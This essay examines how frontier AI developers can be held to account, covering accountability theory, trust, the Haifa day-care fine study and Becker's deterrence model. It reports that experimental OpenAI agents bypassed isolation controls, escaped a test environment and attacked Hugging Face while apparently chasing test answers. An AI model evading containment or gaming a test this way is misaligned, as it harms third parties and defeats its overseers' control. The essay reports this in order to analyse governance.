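# Accountability and credible sanctions for those who control advanced AI

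## What does it mean to hold the controllers of advanced AI to account?

Accountability is a relation in which one party holds power and must explain to another how it used that power. The other party can judge the explanation and impose consequences. Political scientists developed the idea for ministers, civil servants and international organisations. It matters for AI because a few companies, and increasingly governments, decide how to build, test and use the most capable systems, and those decisions affect people who had no part in making them.

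The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each law regulating them sets its own threshold for which companies it covers.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition. In his definition, an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

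The forum need not be the actor's boss, as a court tries people it did not appoint. It also need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to act. In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguished this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which people praise in conscientious organisations. A company could have that virtue and still not be answerable to any forum.

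Andreas Schedler, another political scientist, divided accountability into answerability and enforcement. Answerability is the obligation of officials "to inform about and to explain what they are doing" (quoted in Ackerman 2004, *Accountability & Society*). Enforcement is the capacity to impose sanctions on those who violate their duties. A sanction is a burden imposed for misconduct, such as a fine, damages, a court order, exclusion from a market, dismissal or prison. Bovens preferred the looser word "consequences", partly because many ombudsmen secure redress without formal power to punish.

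Schedler allowed that an act might still be called accountability when one of its elements was missing. Pasquino and Pelizzo (2023), in *The three faces of accountability*, are stricter. They distinguish calling someone to account from holding them to account, and argue that the press and civil society can do only the former. For example, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), more than fifty labour, philanthropic and civic organisations wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in May 2026, asking him to revisit the deal that had allowed OpenAI to complete its for-profit restructuring. The coalition could not reopen the deal itself. Bovens would judge its letter a little more generously, since bad publicity counts as a consequence under the looser definition, but on either view the letter has force only if someone with power over OpenAI acts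 on it.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the scheme to AI as a chain of steps. A user delegates a task to an AI system and a forum asks for an explanation, followed by a reply, a debate, a judgment, a sanction and finally changes to the system. Kun writes that without a sanction "there is no accountability". The model is Magna Carta of 1215, under which the barons of England were to elect twenty-five of their number. Any four of these could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, and if he gave none, the barons could resort to force.

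Kun's chain puts the AI system in the king's place, but the analogy is weak here. *No One to Blame* (2026) points out that an AI system has no concept of punishment and cannot learn from sanctions, so an attempt to hold it to account cannot be completed. Developers do retrain models that misbehave, but retraining is a repair that the developers decide on, much as a carmaker replaces a faulty brake, which leaves open who can compel them to do it. The actors therefore have to be people and organisations.

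### Why publishing is not enough

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models running as agents (software that pursues a task with little human direction) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a report on 26 August. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company acknowledged that the models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and it described new safeguards. The report was useful, but OpenAI chose what went into it, and ordinary readers had no way to make the company answer follow-up questions.

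California Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 30 September and sued on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. But the state says OpenAI did acknowledge to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, 27 of which it had disclosed to the public.

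These are a plaintiff's allegations. OpenAI responded, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), that it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it. If the two numbers are right, the gap between them is a fair measure of how far publishing information falls short of answering for one's conduct. Bovens makes the general point that openness is a precondition of accountability, because a forum needs information, but openness alone does not bring scrutiny by any particular forum.

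### Standards, and who sets them

A forum also needs standards to judge by. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, argue that information and sanctions presuppose shared standards and some agreement on who may apply them. They therefore do not count the unilateral use of force as accountability, though politicians often describe it that way. They also separate accountability from checks and balances. An American president's veto stops a law before it takes effect, whereas impeachment judges conduct after the fact. In AI, requiring a developer to obtain a licence before releasing a model would be a check, and fining the developer for releasing it recklessly would be a form of accountability. Ackerman would also count some procedures before the fact as accountability, such as the American requirement that agencies justify new regulations before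 they take effect. The label matters little, since both sides agree that the prospect of judgment can change what people do beforehand.

Who writes the standard matters more. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage severe risks from its models. According to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), the revision all but removed a pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place. Anthropic's chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The revision shows a weakness in voluntary promises, since a company that rewrites its promise instead of breaking it gives a forum much less to condemn.

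### Misconduct, accident and misuse

Misconduct is a breach of law, duty or public commitment by those who develop or operate AI. Misuse is the use of an AI system to do serious harm, whether by the people who control it or by others. An accident is harm that nobody intended. These categories can overlap, because misconduct is defined by rules, misuse by what somebody did with the system, and accident by intention.

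The Hugging Face attack looks like an accident. Hugging Face's own investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had tried, however badly, to keep them off the internet. California argues that it was still misconduct. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. An accident can also be misconduct because people have duties to prevent accidents, and much of negligence law enforces those duties.

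The scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, could count as misuse, accident and misconduct at once. Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok after users made sexualised deepfakes, or fabricated images, of women and children with it. Those users misused the system. If the company never meant Grok to produce such images, its own part was an accident, and if it neglected a duty to block them, its part was also misconduct. Each label applies to what a particular person or company did, so the users' guilt does not settle whether the company did wrong.

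An act can also fall into one of these categories and not another. A developer that skips a safety test it publicly promised commits misconduct even if the model turns out to be harmless. A government that turns AI against its own population is misusing it, but domestic courts may be unable to find a breach of law if the government wrote a law to permit it.

### Who controls advanced AI, and who can judge them

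A frontier developer can have many forums, such as regulators, state attorneys general, courts, outside auditors, customers and investors. It can also create one, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. The board's rulings on individual cases bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not, and Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds the board.

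A forum can also hold the company's executives and owners to account. The board of directors, shareholders and courts can all judge an executive, but an owner with a controlling stake has less to fear from the board and more from the courts. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands": so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that outsiders can rarely tell who is responsible. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, blame whoever is at the top, blame every member equally, or judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens thinks the last option is the fairest, though it requires the forum to establish who did what. California's named defendants are two OpenAI entities, so the state does not have to sort out which individuals were responsible. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026, and its Attorney General also seeks to hold Sam Altman, the chief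 executive, personally liable for harm that the state attributes to Altman's own reckless conduct.

Operators are the companies, agencies and people who run AI systems, whether or not they built them. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans answers to financial regulators, courts and, to some extent, its customers. An employee who runs an AI agent at work answers to their employer. The developer that supplies the model can also hold operators to account, since it can cut off their access.

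Governments are both forums that regulate AI and actors that use it. These roles conflicted early in 2026, when Anthropic resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons and the US Department of Defense classified the company as a supply-chain risk. Just Security reports that some commentators saw this as political retaliation. *Institutionalizing Horizontal Accountability* (Waldrauch, 1998) distinguishes two ways of holding governments to account, a distinction that the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell helped to develop. Horizontal accountability comes from courts, auditors, ombudsmen and anticorruption bodies, which restrain other parts of the state from within, and vertical accountability comes from below, through voters, a free press and civil society. Other states can also apply pressure.

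Grant and Keohane describe two rival views of who *ought* to be the forum: those who entrusted the actor with its power, or those whom its actions affect. This disagreement explains why World Bank officials consider themselves closely supervised by the states that empowered the Bank, while campaigners for the poor consider it unaccountable. A frontier developer is in a similar position. Its shareholders gave it money and can ask how it was spent. But if a runaway agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital will have given the developer nothing and may have no ongoing relationship with it.

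### Kinds of sanction

Grant and Keohane classify accountability by who does the judging and what penalty they can impose. A superior can damage a subordinate's career, and a funder can withhold money, as states have done with their United Nations dues. Accountability for those who control AI can be classified the same way.

| Who imposes the sanction | Examples | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Fine, order to change a practice, loss of a licence | Developers and operators |
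| Court | Damages, civil penalty, injunction, prison | Companies, executives, some public bodies |
| Market | Lost customers, withdrawn investment | Companies and their owners |
| Employer or board | Lost pay, demotion, dismissal | Executives and staff |
| Voters | Loss of office | Elected politicians |
| Other states | Ban on a product, trade restrictions | Foreign companies and governments |

Market pressure can hold companies to strict standards. Kun notes that makers of networking equipment submit to compatibility tests because nobody would buy a device that works with only some other devices. But Kun judged in 2025 that neither market pressure nor legal requirements were strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.

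Sanctions also differ in what they accomplish, and a single lawsuit may seek several effects. California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, which would punish OpenAI. It wants restitution of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly, which would compensate those who lost it, and court orders to end the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. California also wants OpenAI to surrender profits, which is harder to classify because it takes a gain from the wrongdoer without necessarily giving it to anyone harmed. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's suit seeks a similar mixture, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

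These effects do not substitute for one another. A rich company can pay a fine and carry on. Compensation requires someone who can show a loss, so it is hard to apply when a developer took a grave risk but no harm resulted. An order or a ban can stop the conduct at once, but it may also harm people who did nothing wrong. Just Security doubts that blanket bans on platforms, which also silence lawful users, pass the human-rights tests of legality, necessity and proportionality.

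### What "credible" means

A sanction is credible when the actor expects to suffer it if it misbehaves and somebody finds out. A company can disregard a statute with severe penalties if it thinks nobody will apply them. O'Donnell's definition of horizontal accountability, which Waldrauch records, covers both legal powers and their use in practice: it requires agencies that are "legally enabled and empowered, and factually willing and able" to act. Parliament can grant the legal powers quickly, but willingness and ability are harder to secure, for instance where a regulator has no engineers or a ministry depends on the company it is supposed to discipline.

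A credible sanction may go unused for years, because Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. Whether it deters also depends on its size and how likely it is to be imposed. Long before any penalty, a company's response to smaller demands can also indicate whether it takes the threat of sanctions seriously. If California's account is accurate, OpenAI answered a subpoena with blog posts, as a company might if it expected few consequences for an answer with little substance. The state went to court less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena.

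## Why should trust depend on consequences?

People who use AI systems, or who merely live in a world with them, take a good deal on trust. They did not watch the safety tests, and most of them could not interpret the results if they had. The case for tying their trust to sanctions starts from this ignorance:

1. Outsiders cannot see a developer's motives.
2. Good motives may not last, because people change their minds and companies change their leaders.
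3. Competition rewards developers that cut corners on safety.
4. So outsiders have good reason to trust a developer only where breaking that trust would cost it something.

The first three claims are factual, and recent history illustrates them. On 29 September 2026, the day that six companies signed a safety accord at the White House, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the warnings came months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anyone who trusted OpenAI in the meantime did so without knowing about the warnings. OpenAI also illustrates the second claim, since it began as a nonprofit in 2015 and has since restructured as a for-profit business. The best evidence for the third claim comes from Anthropic and is discussed below.

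The fourth step needs a theory of trust, and the political theorist Russell Hardin offered one in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). For Hardin, trust is a judgment about a particular person and a particular matter: A trusts B to do X. A trusts B because A believes that B has his or her own reasons to take A's interests into account, which Hardin called "encapsulated interest". The usual reason is that B wants the relationship to continue, as when a shopkeeper hopes a customer will return.

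By this standard, much of the public has little ground for trusting a frontier developer. The hospital in the earlier example, which a runaway agent broke into, cannot threaten to take its business elsewhere as a paying customer can. If a court makes the developer pay for the damage, the hospital has a reason to trust the developer, because the hospital's interests become partly the developer's own. Hardin might not have called the result trust. In *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005), Hardin, Karen Cook and Margaret Levi argued that modern societies rely largely on institutions that let people deal with one another when trust is absent.

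In a 2013 talk, *What We Don't Understand About Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill proposed aiming for trustworthiness rather than trying to restore trust, since trusting the untrustworthy is a mistake. For O'Neill, being trustworthy means being competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, and those who are trustworthy should then give people usable evidence of it. One way to do so is to make oneself vulnerable, and O'Neill's example is a shop that takes back socks with no questions asked. A developer that accepts liability for its mistakes does something similar on a larger scale. The prospect of a penalty gives a company a reason to be honest and reliable, but it does not guarantee competence. A company that fears a lawsuit may still not know how to contain its own AI agents.

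Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, argues in *AI and Trust* (2023) that people's instincts are a poor guide to trusting AI. We trust friends because we know their character, which he calls interpersonal trust. We trust strangers, such as airline pilots and restaurant cooks, largely because laws and security technologies make their behaviour predictable, which he calls social trust. He expects people to confuse the two when an AI system talks like a friend but is a service run by a profit-seeking company. He concludes that governments have to create social trust by regulating the companies behind AI and penalising those that break the rules. Some formal models of user trust suggest the same.

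This argument has a gap, though, because a company that breaks its word may lose customers, staff and reputation even if no regulator punishes it. If those losses were enough to make companies keep their promises, formal sanctions would be unnecessary. The AI industry has made many promises that carry no formal penalty, and whether companies have kept them is a useful test.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

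In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model crossed a certain capability threshold, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place in time, it would pause.

The pause commitment was always weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause in a footnote. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still thought the commitment was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

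Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models arrived before the studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

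These reasons stemmed from a worry about competitors. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund also report a more awkward justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

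The new policy commits Anthropic to keeping its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do. It turns more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It also adds a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on overall risk every three to six months. Outside experts must review those reports only in certain circumstances, which did not yet apply to Anthropic's models in February. Williams and Freund at first disliked the revision but came to view it more favourably because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise nobody will keep. They still complain that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework".

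By Anthropic's own account, competition changed what it was willing to promise, as the second and third steps of the argument would lead us to expect. Changing course hurt the company's reputation, but it judged the change worthwhile. Such rewrites are not rare. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July. These later versions are not necessarily weaker, but anyone who relies on the policy has to check every month or two what Anthropic now promises.

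The same history also counts against the strict form of the argument. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous requests, and it switched on stricter safeguards in May 2025 with no regulator forcing it to. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own success, but Williams and Freund also count eleven other companies with such frameworks. A promise without a penalty did change behaviour for more than two years. It gave way when keeping it looked likely to become very expensive, which is also when outsiders would most have wanted to rely on it.

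### What companies did after promising the White House

One company's change of mind is weak evidence for a general claim. The voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies provide a broader test. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. Their eight commitments included testing their models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks and protecting their model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run it. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies complied.

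In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They then searched for documents that each company had published by 31 December 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator the documents showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

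The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The body of the paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

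Companies did best where keeping the promise also served them commercially, and worse where the benefit went mostly to other people, which fits Hardin's account of trust. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues note the market clearly rewards. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

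The scores measure what an outsider could confirm, which may differ from what the companies did. A company that guards its weights well and keeps quiet about it gets a zero, and it may have good security reasons for keeping quiet. Other points were easy to earn. Companies that make no images or audio passed the indicators on watermarking them, and Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also has no comparison group of companies facing penalties for the same commitments, so it cannot show that penalties would have raised any company's score. It does show that, more than a year after most of the companies made their commitments, a diligent outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised. This finding strongly supports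 the first step of the argument but is rather weak evidence for the last.

### The "morally binding" accord

The Trump administration's White House Accord on Super Intelligence addresses some of these complaints. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, along with OpenAI's president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive all their reports.

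The accord is a more serious design than the 2023 commitments, since someone other than the company's managers is supposed to look at the evidence. But it created no new regulatory requirements and named no penalty. President Trump called it morally binding and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The accord itself says that legislation may eventually make sense.

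The auditor's task is also narrow. In the text quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company chooses the controls, so it also decides what they are intended to do. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

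In October the administration's AI task force took a sterner tone. Its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported. The task force's first official meeting that week discussed no new laws or rules. On 3 December it met the companies again, and this time they agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

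| Deadline | What each company undertook to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Deadlines make a difference even without penalties. From 1 January anyone can ask which of the six companies has no auditor, which is much easier to answer than whether a company "empowers" its safety team. But the dates cover only the start of the work, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. The commitment on board committees is even weaker. In the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to have" its committee meet.

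The companies have some reason to fear the White House. The federal government buys their products, and the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year showed that it can hurt a developer that displeases it. But a company cannot tell from the accord what the penalty for missing a deadline would be, or whether it would depend on the breach or on the president's mood. Under Hardin's theory, a trusted party needs a reason to take other people's interests seriously, and fear of unpredictable punishment mainly gives a company a reason to keep the White House happy.

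### What threats cannot do

The moral philosopher Annette Baier gives reason to doubt the whole approach of basing trust on sanctions. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier described trust as accepted vulnerability to another person's possible but unexpected ill will. We can rely on people without trusting them. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk, but he would not have betrayed them by sleeping in. Shoppers who no longer trust one another may still rely on the fear of security guards to stop people from poisoning the food. On Baier's view, a public that relies on a developer's fear of fines is likewise using a substitute for trust it has lost.

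Defenders of sanctions can accept that they are offering reliance rather than trust, since reliance on a company with strong reasons to behave is still worth having. Baier's definition also fits bystanders badly, because the hospital never accepted its vulnerability to anybody's AI agent.

Baier's point about discretion is harder to answer. Entrusting something to people means letting them decide how to look after it, because nobody can write down in advance everything that good care requires. Much of AI safety depends on this kind of discretion. If an engineer sees something odd in a training run and no rule covers it, the engineer has to decide whether to raise it and perhaps delay a launch. The law can punish a company for skipping a required test, but it can do much less about an engineer who ignores something odd. And if a company's lawyers worry about every written record, its engineers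 may write less down.

O'Neill, whose account of trustworthiness seemed to favour sanctions, shares some of this worry. O'Neill's 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, criticised the targets and audits that British governments had imposed on teachers, doctors and other professionals, because they took time away from the work and rewarded whatever was easiest to measure. The lectures compared constant checking to pulling up plants to see how their roots are growing. They called instead for "intelligent accountability", in which institutions keep some room to govern themselves and answer to independent people who understand the work. Anthropic's old thresholds are a small example of what can go wrong, because the company attached a heavy consequence to a measurement it made itself, which gave it a motive to measure badly.

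### The day-care experiment

The best-known evidence that a penalty can backfire comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with the children when parents came late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. The other four were a control group and charged no fine.

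The number of late parents rose over the first few weeks of the fine and settled at roughly twice its original level, although simple deterrence theory predicts a fall. The control group showed no such change. Lateness stayed high after the centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. One is that parents learned from the fine how the centre would react if they were often late. Before, they could not rule out something drastic. Now they knew that the worst they faced was 10 shekels, less than the price of an hour's babysitting. The other explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Parents who had felt guilty about imposing on a teacher now saw themselves as buying a service, and the guilt did not return when the fine was abolished.

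The study shows that adding a penalty can do harm. It doesn't show that fines in general increase misconduct, since a fine of 1,000 shekels would surely have made most parents arrive on time. It also tested only one small fine in one city, among parents and teachers who met every day, and frontier developers and prosecutors have no such warm relations for a fine to damage. Still, both explanations could apply to an AI company. If a statute sets a modest maximum fine for reporting an incident late, a company that had feared something worse now knows the limit, and its staff may come to treat the fine as an ordinary business expense.

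### What follows for AI developers

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguishes a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something forbidden. The Haifa centres meant to impose a sanction but in effect set a price. To avoid doing the same, legislators can make fines large enough to hurt, or use consequences that a company cannot buy its way out of, such as an order to stop using a model. It also helps if the authority says plainly that the company did wrong, which a settlement without an admission does not do.

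The criticisms also matter for deciding what to punish. If finding a problem with a model leads to a penalty, companies will look less hard for problems. Regulators do better to reserve their harshest penalties for concealment and false statements, and to go easier on a company that promptly reports its own mistake. O'Neill would probably agree, since she argued in the same lectures that deception damages trust more than secrecy does.

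The case for sanctions does not justify a fine for every broken voluntary promise, because companies would respond by promising less. The Anthropic case shows how quickly they can rewrite their commitments. Laws that hold developers to their own published frameworks run this risk unless they also set a minimum for what a framework must contain. Good motives still matter when there are sanctions, because staff who care about safety will notice problems that no regulator thought to ask about. Penalties that drive such people out, or lead them to keep quiet, leave the public worse off.

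A heavier penalty for Anthropic alone would probably not have saved the pause commitment. The company complained that keeping it would give the lead to developers who were not similarly restrained, and fining Anthropic for abandoning it would not have restrained them. The complaint, if sincere, is an argument for rules that bind every frontier developer at once. Williams and Freund draw the same conclusion, and add that Anthropic has so far campaigned for such rules less energetically than its own argument would justify.

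## How large and how likely must a penalty be to deter?

Parents at the Haifa day-care centres could compare a fine of 10 shekels with the price of a babysitter. An AI company that wants to skip a safeguard faces a harder calculation, because it knows roughly what it would save but can only guess whether anyone will find out and penalize it.

The economist Gary Becker showed how to combine a penalty's size and likelihood in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. On this view, offenders need not have unusual motives. They face different costs and benefits from other people, and changing those will change what they do.

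### The expected penalty

Suppose a company earns *R* before it pays for a safeguard that costs *c*. If it installs the safeguard, it keeps *R* − *c*. If it skips the safeguard, it keeps the whole of *R* unless it has to pay a penalty *F*, and the chance of that is *p*. On average, skipping leaves it with:

(1 − *p*) × *R* + *p* × (*R* − *F*) = *R* − *pF*

Skipping is therefore unprofitable when *R* − *pF* is less than *R* − *c*, which simplifies to:

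***pF* > *c***

The product *pF* is the expected penalty. If the safeguard costs $100 million and the company has a 10% chance of having to pay, the penalty must exceed $1 billion to deter. If the penalty is $900 million, the expected penalty is only $90 million, so the company comes out $10 million ahead on average by skipping the safeguard. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million if the chance of paying were 50%, and $10 billion if it were 1%. A fine of less than $100 million cannot deter this company on its own, even if the company is certain to pay it. A statutory maximum can therefore make fines ineffective when skipping a safeguard saves enough money.

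The probability *p* is the product of three chances. Somebody has to discover the violation, an authority has to bring a case, and the case has to succeed. If the chances of these are 50%, 40% and 50%, the company has a 10% chance of paying the fine. Doubling any one of these chances deters as much as doubling the fine.

The saving *c* can also be much larger than the price of the safeguard. If a $100 million safeguard delays a launch by three months and loses the company another $400 million in sales, then *c* is $500 million and the penalty must exceed $5 billion. Competition increases the sales lost to a delay, so it also increases the penalty needed to deter. *F* also includes more than the fine. Becker converted prison terms into their monetary equivalent, and one can do the same with lost customers or a court order to withdraw a model.

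Deterrence depends on the company's own estimate of *p*. If it thinks it has a 5% chance of paying when the true figure is 10%, a penalty of $1.5 billion will fail to deter it. Where the possible harm is far greater than the saving, as it may be with a dangerous AI model, legislators have good reason to set the penalty well above the break-even point.

Becker did not think society should try to stop every offence, because police, courts and prisons cost money. He looked for the level of enforcement that minimises the total of the net damage from offences, the expense of catching and convicting offenders, and the social cost of punishing them. Some offences remain at that level because preventing them would increase that total.

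### Certainty and severity in theory

A 10% chance of paying $1 billion and a 50% chance of paying $200 million have the same expected penalty, but whether they deter equally depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A company that dislikes risk will be deterred more by the billion-dollar fine, while one that likes risk will be deterred more by the smaller but likelier fine. A risk-neutral company will treat the two alike because it considers only the expected penalty.

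A government spends less by imposing enormous fines rarely than by imposing smaller ones often, because investigators and courts cost money while a fine only transfers it. Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to let the probability of a fine, *p*, fall almost to zero and raise its size, *F*, to match.

AI regulation should not rely on very harsh penalties that are rarely imposed. As Becker acknowledged, judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh, so raising the penalty *F* can lower the probability of conviction *p*. A company also cannot pay more than it has. And regulators who catch almost nobody learn very little about what companies are doing, which they need to know while they are still working out which practices are dangerous.

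Becker reported that people with experience of the courts tend to believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and observed that none of the prominent theories of crime explained this. In Becker's own framework, it implies that offenders like risk. Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes, including robbery and burglary, across the American states. Both found that crime was lower where conviction was more likely and where punishment was harsher, and the likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect. These findings may not apply to a board of directors. A large company with diversified shareholders has reason to be close to risk-neutral, although an executive who would lose a career over a scandal probably isn't.

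### When users can check and leave

In Becker's condition, an authority imposes the penalty. Customers can also punish a company by leaving if they find out what it has done. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of punishment. It defines trust as checking less often, so trust can be observed, and it can be given a value because each check is a burden on the user.

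In the model, users and developers meet for several rounds. Throughout those rounds, a developer either complies with safety rules or violates them. Users follow one of five strategies:

- Always use the product and never check it.
- Never use it.
- Use it, check every round, and stop after finding a violation.
- Check every round at first, but after a run of good behaviour keep using the product and check only occasionally.
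- Check every round at first, but after a run of violations stay away and look only occasionally to see whether the developer has reformed.

Some made-up numbers show how the payoffs work. Let a developer earn 50 in each round in which a user adopts its product. Safety costs it 10 per round, the penalty for a violation is 2, and the game lasts ten rounds. The average earnings per round are then:

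| Type of user | Complying developer earns | Violating developer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the product and never checks | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Checks, and leaves after a violation | 50 − 10 = 40 | (50 − 2) ÷ 10 = 4.8 |
| Never uses the product | −10 | 0 |

With users who never check, violating earns 8 more than complying, as Becker's condition predicts. The model applies its penalty of 2 to every violation that involves a user, so the penalty serves as *pF*, and it is less than the 10 gained by violating. With users who check, the violator profits in one round and then earns nothing in the other nine. Losing that business is a far heavier sanction than the fine. Even with no fine, a developer that dealt only with such users would comply as long as safety cost less than 45 of the 50 it earned.

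Not all users have to check. If a share *s* of them check and the rest never do, violating earns 48 × (1 − *s*) + 4.8 × *s*, which falls below 40 once *s* is more than about 19%. The other 81% get a safe product without any effort. This makes the arrangement fragile. When every developer complies, users who check get the same product as those who don't, but with more effort. They therefore have a reason to stop, and if too many do, violating will again earn more than 40.

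How quickly they stop depends on how much a check costs. Bashir and colleagues simulated this with different numbers. A safe product was worth 4 to a user and an unsafe one −0.8. Safety cost the developer 0.5, and the penalty was only 0.1, a fifth of that. When checks were cheap, nearly all developers still soon complied. When a check cost 0.5, compliance rose and fell in cycles. Users relaxed, developers took advantage, and users became vigilant again. When a check cost 1, a quarter of what a safe product was worth, most users at first adopted the product without checking. Developers exploited them, and the users abandoned the technology.

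In those simulations, people copied whoever was doing better. Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers that learned by trial and error. Enough of these users kept checking occasionally to make violations unprofitable, so compliance continued at higher checking costs and broke down only when a check cost about 2. When the learners experimented more, 56% of developers complied even at that cost, but when they learned faster, compliance broke down at 1.5. The direction of the effect is fairly robust, but the thresholds are not reliable as forecasts.

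The mathematical analysis finds three simple outcomes that can last:

| Outcome | When it lasts |
|---|---|
| Developers violate and nobody uses AI | Unsafe AI leaves users worse off than no AI |
| Developers violate and everybody uses AI | Unsafe AI is still better for users than none, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety |
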